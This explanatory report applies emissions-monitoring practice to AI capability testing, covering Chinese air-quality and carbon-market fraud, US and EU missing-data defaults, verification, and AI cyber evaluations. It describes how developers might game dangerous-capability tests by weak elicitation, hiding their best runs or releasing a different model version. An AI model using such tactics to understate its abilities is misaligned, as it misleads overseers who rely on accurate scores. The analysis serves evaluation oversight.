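In an AI test, a reference model could take the place of the cylinder of gas with a known concentration. This would be an older model whose usual scores the testers know. They would run it through the complete harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and records what it does. Suppose the reference model usually breaks into eight of the 20 practice networks in the cyber evaluation from the previous section. If it breaks into only three this time, the testers should look for a faulty tool or a network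 that failed to start before they believe a low score for the new model.

A model's score varies from run to run, so the testers would have to repeat the reference test often enough to learn the score's normal range. They would also need access to the same version of the model for years. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, would be safer for this than one its developer might withdraw.

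Just as the linearity test uses three gases, an AI evaluation would need a weak, a middling and a strong reference model to show whether it still separates different levels of ability. Under EPA's guidelines, most readings should also fall between 20% and 80% of a monitor's range. If every new model breaks into 19 or 20 networks in a cyber test, the scores are at the top of the test's range and the testers need harder networks.

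Even a well-calibrated harness can give a misleading score. In a hypothetical case, the harness stops each attempt after 50 commands. The reference model usually stops after 30, so the limit doesn't affect it, and it breaks into its usual eight networks. The new model breaks into four networks with 50 commands but seven with 200. The threshold for stronger safeguards is six, so the developer would have to add them under the 200-command limit but not under the 50-command limit. Keeping the harness fixed makes scores comparable between models, but it may understate what newer models can do.

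One remedy, modelled on the relative accuracy test, is to have an outside team test the same model on the same networks with the best set-up it can devise. If the developer's team breaks into four networks and the outside team into seven, with three in common, together they have shown that the model can break into eight. Counting every network that either team broke into would work like the bias adjustment, because the outside result could only raise the score.

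The multiplier would not carry over to later models. The outside team's score was 1.75 times the developer's, but if the next model broke into 12 of the 20 networks in the developer's test, the same multiplier would give an impossible score of 21. A chimney monitor that reads 3% low will probably keep doing so until someone repairs it, whereas a new model may respond very differently to the same set-up. The outside team would therefore have to test each major model separately.

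Agreement between the teams would also be weaker evidence than agreement between two measurements in a chimney. If both teams break into four networks, they may have found the model's limit, or neither may have tried hard enough. The developer would need to set a minimum effort for the outside team, much as EPA set minimum standards for its testers. Both teams should report every run. In a relative accuracy test, the tester can leave up to three runs out of the calculation as long as nine remain, but has to report those runs too.

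## Manipulation of monitored data in China

Calibration can show that an instrument works, but people who benefit from a low reading can still discard its results or tamper with what reaches it. Researchers and regulators have found signs of both in Chinese cities' air quality figures, power plants' chimney readings and the coal tests used in the national carbon market. City figures became much more accurate once monitoring stations sent their readings straight to the central government, but automatic reporting could not guarantee that the instruments were sampling representative air.

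### City readings just below the target

From 2000, 113 Chinese cities had to report their air pollution every day. The central government counted a "blue-sky day" whenever a city's air pollution index stayed below 100. Between 2006 and 2010, these days earned a city up to 20 points in a yearly environmental assessment, which affected its officials' chances of promotion:

points = 20 × (share of blue-sky days − 30%) ÷ 55%

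A city scored 18.2 points if 80% of the days in a year were blue-sky days, and the full 20 if the share reached 85%. The difference is about 18 days, so a city could close the gap by slightly lowering its pollution figures on 18 days that had just missed the cut-off.

Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested whether cities did this. They obtained daily figures for 2001 to 2010, including confidential data on each pollutant, and focused on PM10, the particles up to 10 micrometres across that caused 74% of missed blue-sky days. Because PM10 levels depend on the weather and on thousands of polluters, days just below the cut-off should be about as common as days just above it. But 61 cities, 55% of the sample, had significantly more days just below it. Chance alone would have produced about six such cities.

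A city could also have cut its pollution honestly, for example by closing factories when it risked missing the target. Ghanem and Zhang argue that closures would produce more clean days but not a sharp break at the cut-off, because no city can control its air that precisely. They found no such break for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely prevented a city from having a blue-sky day. The signs of manipulation were strongest on clear days with little wind, when a false figure would have been hard to notice.

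Their test can't detect a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because this would lower all the figures without creating a break. It also doesn't measure on how many days a city changed its readings. A later paper, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020), estimates that Beijing manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days each year.

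Cities could lower their reported PM10 levels without inventing numbers. The rules required only 12 hours of data for a daily average, so a city could discard the most polluted hours and blame faulty equipment.

### What automatic reporting changed

The government automated city monitoring in three waves, with deadlines in January 2013, January 2014 and November 2014. Until then, local environmental bureaus had collected the readings and submitted them without outside checks. Under the new system, stations sent their readings to the central government in real time, and software flagged stations whose readings differed from those of nearby stations. A daily PM10 average now required 20 hours of data.

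*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities before and after monitoring was automated. The stations kept the same PM10 instruments and methods, and there was no reason for pollution to rise on the day a city switched. Yet reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation, while satellite measurements of haze showed no jump.

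Cities could switch before their deadline, so some might have chosen a season when falling pollution would hide the effect. Greenstone and colleagues therefore looked separately at cities that switched on the deadline, and found an even larger jump of 57 micrograms. They also checked that the stricter rule on hours of data could not explain the result. Reported levels were still higher 7 to 12 months later, and the figures no longer bunched below the cut-offs in the air quality standards.

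The problem varied widely between cities. Of the 74 with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had a statistically significant jump. Poorer cities tended to underreport more, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had found stronger signs of manipulation in richer ones. Both findings can be true because the earlier test detected only manipulation around the cut-off, while automation exposed underreporting at any level.

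This is good evidence that much of the error had come from the people handling the data, since the PM10 instruments were the same throughout. But officials could still interfere with the air before it reached those instruments. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that in October 2016, almost two years after the last deadline for automation, the authorities arrested five environmental protection officials in Xi'an for sabotaging air samplers, partly by obstructing their intakes. That December, China's top court and prosecutor's office made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime.

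An obstructed sampler produces wrong readings even if it transmits them on time and unaltered. Comparing them with readings from neighbouring stations might expose the obstruction, but only if the samplers there are working properly.

### Chimney monitors checked against satellites

Power plants had a similar incentive to report low readings when China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide in July 2014. In most regions, the maximum concentration in a plant's exhaust fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre. In heavily polluted and populous "key regions", such as the area around Beijing, it fell to 50. Large polluters already had continuous monitors in their chimneys and had to upload the hourly readings to public websites.

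*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared these readings with NASA satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide in the air. The full sample covered 256 coal plants in four provinces. The comparison used 35 relatively isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the power plant capacity within 35 kilometres, so that other plants would affect the satellite data less.

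| Region | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in chimney readings | Change in satellite data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Key regions | 50 | −50.9% | +0.4% |

The percentages are logarithmic changes, and a logarithmic fall of 50.9% is an ordinary fall of about 40%. Outside the key regions, the fall in the satellite data was about 64% as large as the fall in the monitor data. The two measurements should not match exactly, because the satellite also detects sulphur dioxide from other sources. For even more isolated plants, both methods showed a fall of about 27%.

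At the same 64% ratio, the satellite should have recorded a fall of about 33% in the key regions. The satellite estimate was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −19% to +20%. However, this group had few plants, and the estimate from their monitors was also imprecise, so the mismatch is less certain than it appears in the table.

Karplus and colleagues consider it plausible that some plants falsified their readings or left out bad ones. In the key regions, plants reported much better compliance after data gaps that averaged 19 days. Elsewhere, the readings changed little after such gaps. The researchers also found no rise in sulphur dioxide at neighbouring factories that could have hidden a real fall at the power plants.

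Alternatively, the monitors may have been accurate but covered only part of the plant. An operator could move production to dirtier units that had no monitor, so that recorded emissions fell while total emissions did not. Checking the calibration or the data connection would not reveal this. An inspector would have to compare the list of monitors with the list of boilers and find out which boilers were running.

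Cheating was far from universal. At first, plants in the key regions reported meeting the new limit in only about half of their hours, which means many were uploading readings that showed them breaking the law. But the penalties encouraged dishonesty, because China had historically punished false data less severely than emissions above the limit.

### Coal tests in the carbon market

China's national carbon market opened in July 2021, initially for power plants only. Operators calculated their carbon dioxide emissions from the coal they burned, and those that had not tested the coal's carbon content had to use a high default figure. This encouraged operators to test their coal, but it also gave those that had not done so a reason to forge test results.

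The coal plant from the previous section shows how much a test could be worth. It emits 236,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the default carbon content is 25% higher than that of its coal:

emissions with the default = 236,500 × 1.25 = 295,625 tonnes

gain from a test = 295,625 − 236,500 = 59,125 tonnes

At an illustrative price of 50 yuan a tonne, the test would save the plant about 3 million yuan a year. This saving would be legitimate if the operator had tested its coal. Otherwise, it could no longer sample the coal it had burned, so it had to accept the default or forge a result. Testing a false sample that contained 5% less carbon than the plant's real coal would hide another 11,825 tonnes of emissions, worth about 590,000 yuan.

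Under the 2021 trading rules, a plant that broke its reporting obligations faced a fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan, according to *Regulating Emissions Data Quality, Cost, and Intergovernmental Relations* (Chen and Li, 2023). The maximum fine was about 1% of the gain in this example, and the gain would have exceeded it at any allowance price above about half a yuan. A plant that did not correct its report in time could also lose free allowances the following year.

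The consequences of tampering could be mild. In a case from Ordos in Inner Mongolia, made public in July 2021, a materials company had given its verifier tampered emissions reports. The local environmental authority ordered the company to have everything inspected again and supply accurate data. Chen and Li note that the account of the case mentioned no fine.

The environment ministry then sent out 31 inspection groups between October and December 2021. They focused on the major firms that provided coal testing, consulting and verification, and on those firms' clients. This was efficient because one dishonest adviser might have helped many plants cheat. The inspectors made on-site checks of sampling, laboratory testing, verification and report writing. Common problems included false coal samples, forged or altered reports, and verifiers who skipped required steps.

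In March 2022 the ministry publicly named four firms. Dünnenberger and colleagues recount that one of them, Zhongtan Nengtou, had advised companies to submit false coal samples and had forged test reports. Two others, SinoCarbon and Qingdao Xinuo, had ignored obvious problems in the reports they verified and treated site visits as a formality.

Chen and Li call the ministry's campaign a powerful deterrent and say it led firms to promise improvements. Their example, a statement SinoCarbon published on the day the ministry named the firm, is weak evidence that anyone's behaviour changed.

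Automation would have prevented only some of this fraud. If laboratories sent their results directly to the government, nobody could alter a report on its way there. But a laboratory that received a false sample would still send an accurate result for the wrong coal.

### How China responded

The ministry lowered the default, which made forged tests less profitable. If the default for the example plant fell from 25% to 15% above its coal's real carbon content, the gain would shrink from 59,125 to 35,475 tonnes. A lower default also weakens the incentive to do a real test, and a plant with unusually carbon-rich coal might then be better off not testing.

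Operators must now report data every month, including the amount of fuel burned and its carbon content, within 40 days of the month's end. This leaves them much less time to fabricate test results for coal they have already burned. They can also connect their meters directly to the national platform. Operators need provincial approval for a data quality control plan, and municipal, provincial and national officials check their emissions reports.

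China's 2024 emissions trading regulation raised fines for reporting violations to between five and ten times the illegal gain, with minimum penalties where the gain is small or impossible to determine. It also covers verifiers and technical service firms. In serious cases, a verification agency can lose the right to work in the market.

For the example plant, a fine on this scale would be roughly 15 to 30 million yuan. If cheating earns a plant 3 million yuan and the fine is five times as much, cheating loses money on average once the chance of a fine exceeds 20%. With a fine of ten times the gain, the threshold falls to 10%. The old maximum of 30,000 yuan would not have deterred a plant that could keep its gain, even if the authorities had caught every offender.

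China has since extended the market to steel, cement and aluminium. In February 2026, the ministry required verifiers for the next phase to check the 2025 data and submit the reports by 31 December 2026. This phase will test the controls on operators with less experience of the market. A representative of a development organisation told Dünnenberger and colleagues that most errors are unintentional, because operators often don't know how to calculate or report their emissions. That makes fraud harder to spot, since a suspicious figure from a steel plant new to the market may well be a mistake.

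The same interviewee said the reforms had made data fraud much harder. Outside researchers can't easily check this, because the national market's data are available to officials but not to the public. Karplus and colleagues could study the chimney readings because provinces published them, while Ghanem and Zhang needed confidential data to examine the cities' figures.

### What automatic logs would protect in an AI test

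If the software in the cyber evaluation from earlier sections sent every command and result to an outside body as the test ran, the developer could no longer delete a successful attempt or change the score afterwards. The Chinese cities' figures suggest that this could matter a great deal, particularly when a model has broken into exactly six networks, the threshold for stronger safeguards.

But the developer would still make several important choices before the log begins, including which version of the model to test. Developers may continue training a model after testing it, for ordinary commercial reasons, and the version they release may be more capable. The log would then accurately describe a different model from the one released, just as a laboratory can correctly analyze the wrong coal sample.

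An outsider could check that the released model is the one that was tested by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a model's files, and in practice any change to the files changes the code. It would not cover software outside those files, such as the tools the product gives the model, so the outsider should also repeat a few tasks on the released product.

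The developer also chooses the model's prompts (its instructions) and tools. In this respect an AI test is easier to check than an air sampler, because the log can record the full prompts and every tool, while a PM10 reading does not show whether something was blocking the intake. An expert reading the log could notice vague instructions or a tool that kept crashing, but would have to try other prompts to learn whether better ones would have raised the score.

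The software can count and time attempts, but it can't show how much thought the engineers put into improving the set-up between attempts. A developer might also try the model informally on another system before the official test begins. If those trials went better than the official ones, leaving them out would have the same effect as running a boiler with no monitor. The test plan should therefore require the developer to log every run on the chosen tasks, starting with the first. Outsiders would need access to the developer's computing records and staff, as well as the test log, to check this.

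Statistical tests would be less useful for detecting manipulation in AI evaluations than they were in China. Ghanem and Zhang had up to ten years of daily figures for each city, or about 3,650 readings. A developer that released four models a year would produce only 40 results in ten years, too few for a cluster just below the threshold to be strong evidence of manipulation. Pooling results from several developers would help only if they used similar tests and thresholds.

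Evaluators would therefore depend more on evidence that the developer does not control, just as the power plants did not control the satellite data. This evidence could come from another team's tests of the same model, or from investigations of real cyberattacks that used it. It might be cruder than the developer's own logs. The satellite was also much less precise than a chimney monitor, but it could still cast doubt on a large reported fall in sulphur dioxide.

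Penalties also affect whether a developer reports honestly. A developer that reports a score of six has to pay for stronger safeguards and may have to delay a release. If it would lose less by testing the wrong version or hiding its best runs, even if caught, it would have the same incentive to cheat as a Chinese plant that faced a smaller penalty for false data than for excess emissions.

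## Filling missing data with conservative default values

Emissions monitors break down, and an operator that could report zero emissions for the missing hours would save money every time. Regulators therefore make operators fill gaps with a conservative default value, a figure high enough that losing data should cost more than collecting them. AI developers could apply the same principle by assuming that a model has each dangerous ability on an agreed list until they have tested for it. Anthropic and OpenAI have come close to this by adopting stronger safeguards when their tests could not rule an ability out.

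### The American ladder for sulphur dioxide

In the Acid Rain Program, the default for a missing sulphur dioxide reading depends on how long the outage lasts and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of the plant's operating hours in which the monitor produced valid data. Under eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, the operator calculates availability over the last 8,760 operating hours, or a year of non-stop running. A monitor that missed 350 of those hours has an availability of 96%.

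The table shows the steps in section 75.33 of the federal regulations, eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. The last column applies them to an invented coal-fired plant whose monitor read 390 parts per million (ppm) in the hour before an outage and 410 in the hour after.

| Availability | Length of outage | What the operator enters for each missing hour | Example |
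|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after | 400 ppm |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average above if higher | 500 ppm |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after | 400 ppm |
| 90% to below 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average above if higher | 550 ppm |
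| 80% to below 90% | Any | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | 650 ppm |
| Below 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration | 2,000 ppm |

The 90th percentile is the value that 90% of the readings do not exceed. The maximum potential concentration is an estimate of the highest concentration the plant's fuel could produce.

Suppose the monitor fails for 30 hours while 4.8 million cubic feet of exhaust flow up the chimney each hour. In the hourly formula for chimney measurements, the constant for sulphur dioxide is 0.000000166 pounds per cubic foot for each ppm:

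at 96% availability: 0.000000166 × 500 × 4,800,000 × 30 = 11,952 pounds, or 6.0 US tons

at 75% availability: 0.000000166 × 2,000 × 4,800,000 × 30 = 47,808 pounds, or 23.9 US tons

If the real concentration stayed at 400 ppm, the plant emitted 4.8 tons. Its operator over-reports by 1.2 tons with the reliable monitor and by 19.1 tons with the unreliable one, and needs allowances for the excess.

The higher figure applies to every hour of a long outage, which gives the operator a strong reason to finish repairs within a day. At 96% availability, the operator reports 3.8 tons for a 24-hour outage. If the repair takes one hour longer, the operator must report all 25 hours at 500 ppm, and the total rises to 5.0 tons.

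The operator also recalculates availability during the outage, so a plant can move down the table before the outage ends. Thirty missing hours lower availability by about 0.3 percentage points. A monitor that starts at 96% stays above 95%, but one that starts at 95.2% falls below it after roughly 18 hours, and the operator records the remaining hours at 550 ppm.

Under the eCFR, an operator can avoid defaults by installing a certified backup monitor and reporting its readings instead. A plant with a scrubber can use a lower default if it shows that the scrubber was working properly. At 75% availability, the example plant could then enter 1.25 times its highest recent reading taken while the scrubber was running, or its maximum expected concentration, whichever was higher. If that highest reading was 650 ppm, the default would be at least 813 ppm instead of 2,000 ppm.

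Under the ladder, a gap can still lower reported emissions. Suppose a plant without a scrubber burns high-sulphur coal for ten hours while its monitor is out of service. The real concentration is 700 ppm, but at 96% availability the operator enters 400 ppm. The operator could not do this indefinitely, because each gap lowers availability, but a monitor that starts at 99.8% could miss about 420 hours before its availability dropped below 95%.

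Long gaps are much harder to exploit. In the heavily polluted regions of China that Karplus and colleagues studied, plants reported better compliance after gaps that averaged 19 days. Under the American rules, a plant that ran throughout a 19-day gap would have had to fill all 456 hours with at least the 90th percentile of its earlier readings. Even a monitor with 99.8% availability at the start would have fallen below 95% before the end.

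### European defaults for monitors and other data

Europe uses a simpler rule for chimney monitors. Under Article 45 of the Monitoring and Reporting Regulation, in the version published by EUR-Lex (2024), the operator replaces each missing hour of concentration data with this value:

default = average concentration + 2 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread around their average. Both figures normally cover the whole reporting year, though an annex to the European Commission's regulation allows another period if there were special circumstances when the data were lost.

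The coal plant from the section on measurement emits 29.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour at a concentration of 12%. If its concentration averages 12% over the year with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the default is 13%, which gives 32.3 tonnes an hour. Using the default for 30 hours of missing data would add about 75 tonnes to the plant's reported emissions, worth roughly €5,900 at the July 2026 allowance price. If the readings follow a bell curve, the default is higher than about 98% of them. A plant with more erratic readings would pay more, since a standard deviation of 2 points would raise the default to 16%.

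This default does not rise with the length of the outage or the monitor's past failures, as the American figure does. Instead, if a monitor is out for more than five consecutive days, the operator must inform the authority and propose improvements. When the missing reading is something other than a concentration, such as the exhaust flow, the operator estimates it from the materials or energy that went through the plant, then checks the estimate against the readings it still has.

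Plants that calculate their emissions from fuel have gaps in their data when meters break or samples go missing. Article 66 requires operators to fill these gaps with "conservative surrogate data" but lets them choose the method. If the monitoring plan has no written procedure for the gap, the operator must write one and submit it for approval.

Suppose the gas-fired power station loses its meter readings for three days while generating 5,500 megawatt-hours of electricity. It normally burns 0.150 tonnes of gas per megawatt-hour, but the figure has sometimes reached 0.156. Using the higher rate would raise the estimate of gas burned from 825 tonnes to 858 and add about 89 tonnes of carbon dioxide to the station's report.

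Hoffmann and colleagues describe Germany's rules, under which an operator first tries to reconstruct the missing data. If it can't, it may choose a less accurate method, a related measurement, past records or an estimate backed by an expert. California is more prescriptive, with tiered rules for fuel data much like the American ones for sulphur dioxide. An operator with more than 90% of the data uses the average of the values before and after the gap. Between 80% and 90%, it uses the highest value from that year and the two before. Below 80%, it uses the greater of the highest value on record and the regulator's own default.

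The European approach depends more on the operator's judgement, so a verifier has to check it. Under the European Commission's verification rules, the verifier examines whether the method suited the gap. If the operator could not get a new method approved in time, the verifier checks that the new method does not understate emissions. The verifier also examines how well the operator's controls prevent gaps.

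The most serious gap is a missing report. Under Article 70, the authority must make its own conservative estimate of a plant's emissions if the operator misses the deadline, if no verifier has properly checked the report, or if the report breaks the monitoring rules. It can also do so if the operator fails to correct small errors that a verifier has listed.

Article 70 gives no formula for the estimate. For the power station, an authority might assume that it ran at full capacity all year. If that assumption gave 400,000 tonnes instead of the actual 268,800, the operator would need allowances for another 131,200 tonnes, costing about €10.3 million. This gives the operator a strong reason to produce an acceptable report.

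### Whether the ladder made monitors more reliable

American monitors now lose very little data. *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* (1997) examined 5.32 million hourly records from the second quarter of 1996. Operators had substituted data less than 3% of the time, and the median availability of all sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxide and flow monitors was 98%. By 2020 the median was 99.8% for sulphur dioxide monitors, 99.6% for nitrogen oxide rates and 99.9% for exhaust flow, according to EPA (2021).

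EPA points out that operators have an incentive to keep availability high, because low availability leads to higher defaults. That is plausible, but the figures do not show how much of the improvement the ladder caused. The 1996 data already come from plants subject to substitution rules, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Manufacturers may also have built better monitors since then, and many old coal-fired units have closed.

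The lengths of outages could provide better evidence. If operators respond to the ladder, many more repairs should end just before the 24-hour limit than just after it, much as Chinese cities' readings bunched below the blue-sky cut-off. EPA publishes the hourly data needed to test this.

Default values cost some operators money. EPA (2021) examined reports from 3,963 units for 2015 to 2019 and found that 0.6% of the hourly data were substitute values. About 42% of these came from the methods most likely to overstate emissions, but for sulphur dioxide the harshest methods accounted for the smallest share of substituted hours.

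The thresholds were controversial at first. A 1995 settlement of lawsuits over the monitoring rules required EPA to review whether the availability levels that trigger higher defaults were appropriate (EPA, *Acid Rain Program*, 1998). EPA had to base the review on several years of data from working monitors. This is a sensible way to adjust a default that starts as an informed guess.

### Companies that could not rule an ability out

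An AI developer that does not test for an ability has no high score to report, just as an operator without a monitor would have no emissions to report. Under a conservative default, the developer would have to apply the safeguards that its safety framework prescribes for that ability until a test showed they were unnecessary.

Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included tighter security against theft of the model and filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required the protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The company had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models.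 The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise.

In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the system as "High" for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first that OpenAI treated as "High" for cyber capability, again as a precaution, according to the model's system card, or safety report.

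OpenAI went further on 7 August 2026. Reuters reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached "Critical", the top cyber level in its framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, more than three weeks before it formally placed the model at that level on 1 September.

In all four cases the company had tested the model and found the evidence inconclusive. The tests were more like an emissions monitor with a wide margin of error than one that has stopped working. No outside authority set the higher level, and each company decided how much evidence would rule out an ability. These cases also can't show how often developers have had similar doubts but released a model without stronger safeguards.

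### A graded default for cyberattacks

Developers who can't run a perfect test can usually still run an imperfect one, so a default for AI would also need steps. The hypothetical cyber evaluation from earlier sections has 20 practice networks and allows two engineers four weeks for elicitation. A score of six triggers stronger safeguards. In the table below, the model breaks into four networks in every test that is run.

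The developer can set the defaults from its logs of earlier tests, much as an operator uses its last 720 valid hours. Suppose it has tested ten earlier models. Between the end of the second week and the end of the fourth, nine of them gained no more than two networks and the other gained three. The largest gain between the first day and the end was six networks.

| Evidence | Default | Score entered | Result |
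|---|---|---|---|
| Full four weeks, and an outside team finds nothing more | None | 4 | No stronger safeguards |
| Full four weeks, but one network failed to start | Count that network as broken into | 5 | No stronger safeguards |
| Only two weeks of elicitation | Add 2, the most that nine of the ten models gained | 6 | Stronger safeguards |
| Only one day of elicitation | Add 6, the largest earlier gain | 10 | Stronger safeguards |
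| No test | Assume the highest level in the framework | None | Safeguards for the highest level |

A developer that stopped testing after two weeks could remove the default by completing the other two weeks. If the model still broke into only four networks, the developer could release it without the stronger safeguards. The extra testing would be worthwhile whenever it cost less than those safeguards.

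Developers could still sometimes benefit from stopping early. Suppose another model has broken into three networks after two weeks and would reach six after four weeks. With the default, the developer enters five and avoids the stronger safeguards. Adding three networks, the largest gain any earlier model made from that point, would have prevented this, but it would also have burdened more developers whose models would not have improved.

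Results from earlier models may not reliably predict how much a new one will gain from elicitation, but the default can be inaccurate as long as it usually makes finishing the test more attractive than stopping. If new models start to gain more in the last two weeks of the test, the approver can raise the default, and any developer that disagrees with it can run the full test.

### What the maximum would be

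The maximum potential concentration has a physical basis, because coal can release only as much sulphur as it contains. Nobody can calculate a similar limit for an AI model. If the default were that an untested model could do anything, no developer could justify a release.

Safety frameworks provide a practical substitute because each has a limited number of levels. The bottom row of the table uses the highest level, though the model's real ability may exceed it. Under OpenAI's framework, an untested model would count as Critical for cyber capability.

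This would be excessive for a small model that is plainly weaker than others the developer has tested. German operators can estimate a missing figure from a related measurement, and a developer could do much the same. If the small model did worse than a fully tested one on a broad range of general tasks, including programming, the developer could enter the stronger model's cyber score for it, provided the developer showed that it had not specially trained the small model in hacking.

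That option would not help with a developer's most capable model, which has no stronger predecessor. Using the previous model's level would also be risky. OpenAI went from its first High designation for cyber capability to its first Critical one in about seven months, so a default based on the previous model could soon be a level too low.

It is also impossible to list everything an AI model might do, whereas a power station has a few source streams and a verifier can walk around the site looking for others. A default could therefore cover only abilities named in the test plan, not those nobody had thought of. The approver could at least add new abilities to the list as researchers identified them, and treat them as present in any model that the developer had not yet tested for them.

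### Tests that only fill the gap

A harsh default gives a developer a reason to run a test, but not necessarily a good one. China's harsh default for coal led some plants to forge test results. A developer could avoid the default without forging anything, by running a quick test with poor instructions, getting a low score and arguing that the ability had now been tested.

A graded default makes brief testing less rewarding, because a day of testing replaces the worst assumption with one that is still severe. The approver would also need rules for when a test counts. EPA counts an hour of data only if the monitor has passed its quality checks. Similarly, a cyber test might count only if the older reference model had performed as usual on the same networks and the logs showed that the engineers had used the planned time and computing power.

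High scores should count even if the test fails these checks, provided the break-ins are genuine, because only low scores need evidence of effort.

Logs don't record how hard the engineers tried, so the top row of the table requires an outside team as well as the full four weeks. A developer that couldn't arrange an outside team in time might have to add a network or two to its score, which would be a small penalty if its own testing had been thorough.

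### Defaults that cost nothing

Conservative defaults work in emissions trading because operators must surrender an allowance for each extra tonne. A default burdens an AI developer only if the higher level it assigns brings duties the developer would not otherwise have. Anthropic had to have its ASL-3 protections ready before it could release Claude Opus 4 with them, but extending them to later models should cost much less. A developer with such protections in place might prefer to skip the tests, accept the default and release its models as before.

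This could be acceptable if the protections were adequate for anything the model could do. But without a test, the developer would not know whether the model had also passed the next threshold. An untested ability should therefore default to the highest level, even if the developer already has the safeguards for a lower one.

An approver could also impose a direct cost, for example by restricting an untested model to a small group of customers. Over four weeks, a major developer would probably lose far more in sales than it would spend on the test, which requires two engineers' pay for that period plus computing power. The restriction would end once the developer completed the test, so a developer that planned ahead would never face it.

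But defaults that are too high would harm other people. An operator that overstates its sulphur dioxide emissions buys more allowances than it needs, but if a developer overstates a model's cyber ability, its filters may block legitimate requests from people trying to protect their own networks. This is a good reason to keep the default temporary and to give trusted security teams access to the model while testing continues.

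Finally, a developer can change a default that it imposes on itself without a regulator's approval. Under Article 70, the authority sets an operator's emissions figure if the operator doesn't submit an acceptable report. An AI regulator with the same power could assign a model to the highest level if the developer hadn't submitted an acceptable test report by the release date.

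## Verifying the annual report

An operator's emissions report counts only once a verifier has found it satisfactory. The European Commission's verification regulation sets out how the verifier decides this and requires the operator to supply whatever the verification needs. AI developers have no such duty, so the assessors that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026 had to negotiate what they could see.

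### Accepting the job and planning the work

Before taking on a plant, the verifier checks whether it has the right licence, enough competent staff and enough time. The time needed depends on how complex the plant and its monitoring plan are, how good the operator's records and controls are, and how small an error the verifier must be able to find. Under a fixed fee, the verifier would lose money every time it followed up a suspicious figure, so the contract must let it charge for extra hours if it finds errors or the records are more complicated than it expected.

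The verifier then carries out a strategic analysis, an overview of the plant's fuels, equipment, meters and data systems. It checks that it has the latest approved version of the monitoring plan and that the authority knows about any changes. The operator must give the verifier its risk assessment, evidence that the meters are accurate enough, and its correspondence with the authority. A new verifier also gets the previous year's verification report.

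Next comes the risk analysis, which involves three kinds of risk:

- Inherent risk is the chance that a figure is seriously wrong before anyone checks it, for example because an employee types in meter readings by hand.
- Control risk is the chance that the operator's own checks miss the error.
- Detection risk is the chance that the verifier misses it too.

Together they determine the risk that the verifier passes a bad report. The regulation gives no formula, but auditors often multiply the three:

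verification risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the verifier puts the inherent risk at 50% and the control risk at 40%, and wants a verification risk of no more than 5%. It can then accept a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4), or 25%. If better controls halved the control risk to 20%, it could accept a detection risk of 50% and check a smaller sample. These percentages are judgements. The verifier tests the operator's controls before relying on them because the control risk affects how much it has to check.

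The resulting verification plan lists the checks, the controls to test and the data to sample. The verifier must revise the plan if the risks turn out to be higher or lower than expected.

### Tracing the figures back to the meter

The verifier traces the data from the first reading to the annual total. At the gas-fired power station from earlier sections, the verifier might choose several months, compare the operator's spreadsheet with the meter's records for those months, and redo the calculations.

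The verifier also looks for implausible figures. If a power station normally burns 0.150 tonnes of gas per megawatt-hour of electricity but reports 0.130 for August, the operator has to explain the drop and provide evidence. The cause might be a more efficient turbine or a few days of missing readings.

Some of the best evidence comes from outside the plant. Since a 2024 amendment, verifiers have had to compare the report's information about fuel suppliers with invoices, delivery notes and contracts. They also confirm that the operator hasn't reported using more of a supplier's fuel than it bought, after allowing for stocks. An operator that hid some of its gas use would therefore have to explain why it bought more gas than it reported burning.

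When a sample contains an error, the verifier asks what caused it and decides whether to check more data. A single typing mistake may need only a correction, whereas a faulty spreadsheet formula could affect the whole year's data.

On the site visit, the verifier inspects the meters, interviews staff and looks for emission sources missing from the plan. It can skip the visit at certain simple plants, such as smaller ones that burn only natural gas, if all the data are available remotely. It needs the authority's approval to do so unless the plant's emissions are very low. A verifier can't skip its first visit to a plant, a visit after significant changes to the monitoring plan, or three yearly visits in a row.

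### Corrections and the four opinions

The verifier tells the operator about errors as it finds them, and the operator must correct them. Before the verification report goes out, a reviewer who did none of the checking goes through the verifier's file and judges whether the evidence is sufficient. The verifier then gives one of four opinions:

- The emissions report is satisfactory.
- It contains material misstatements that the operator did not correct.
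- The scope of the verification was too limited, for example because data were missing or the authority had not approved the monitoring plan.
- The operator departed from its plan or permit in ways that leave too much unclear for the verifier to give reasonable assurance.

The verifier explains how large each uncorrected error is and why it is or isn't material. Corrected errors appear only in the verifier's internal file, which the authority can ask to see. The verifier also recommends improvements and checks the following year whether the operator made them.

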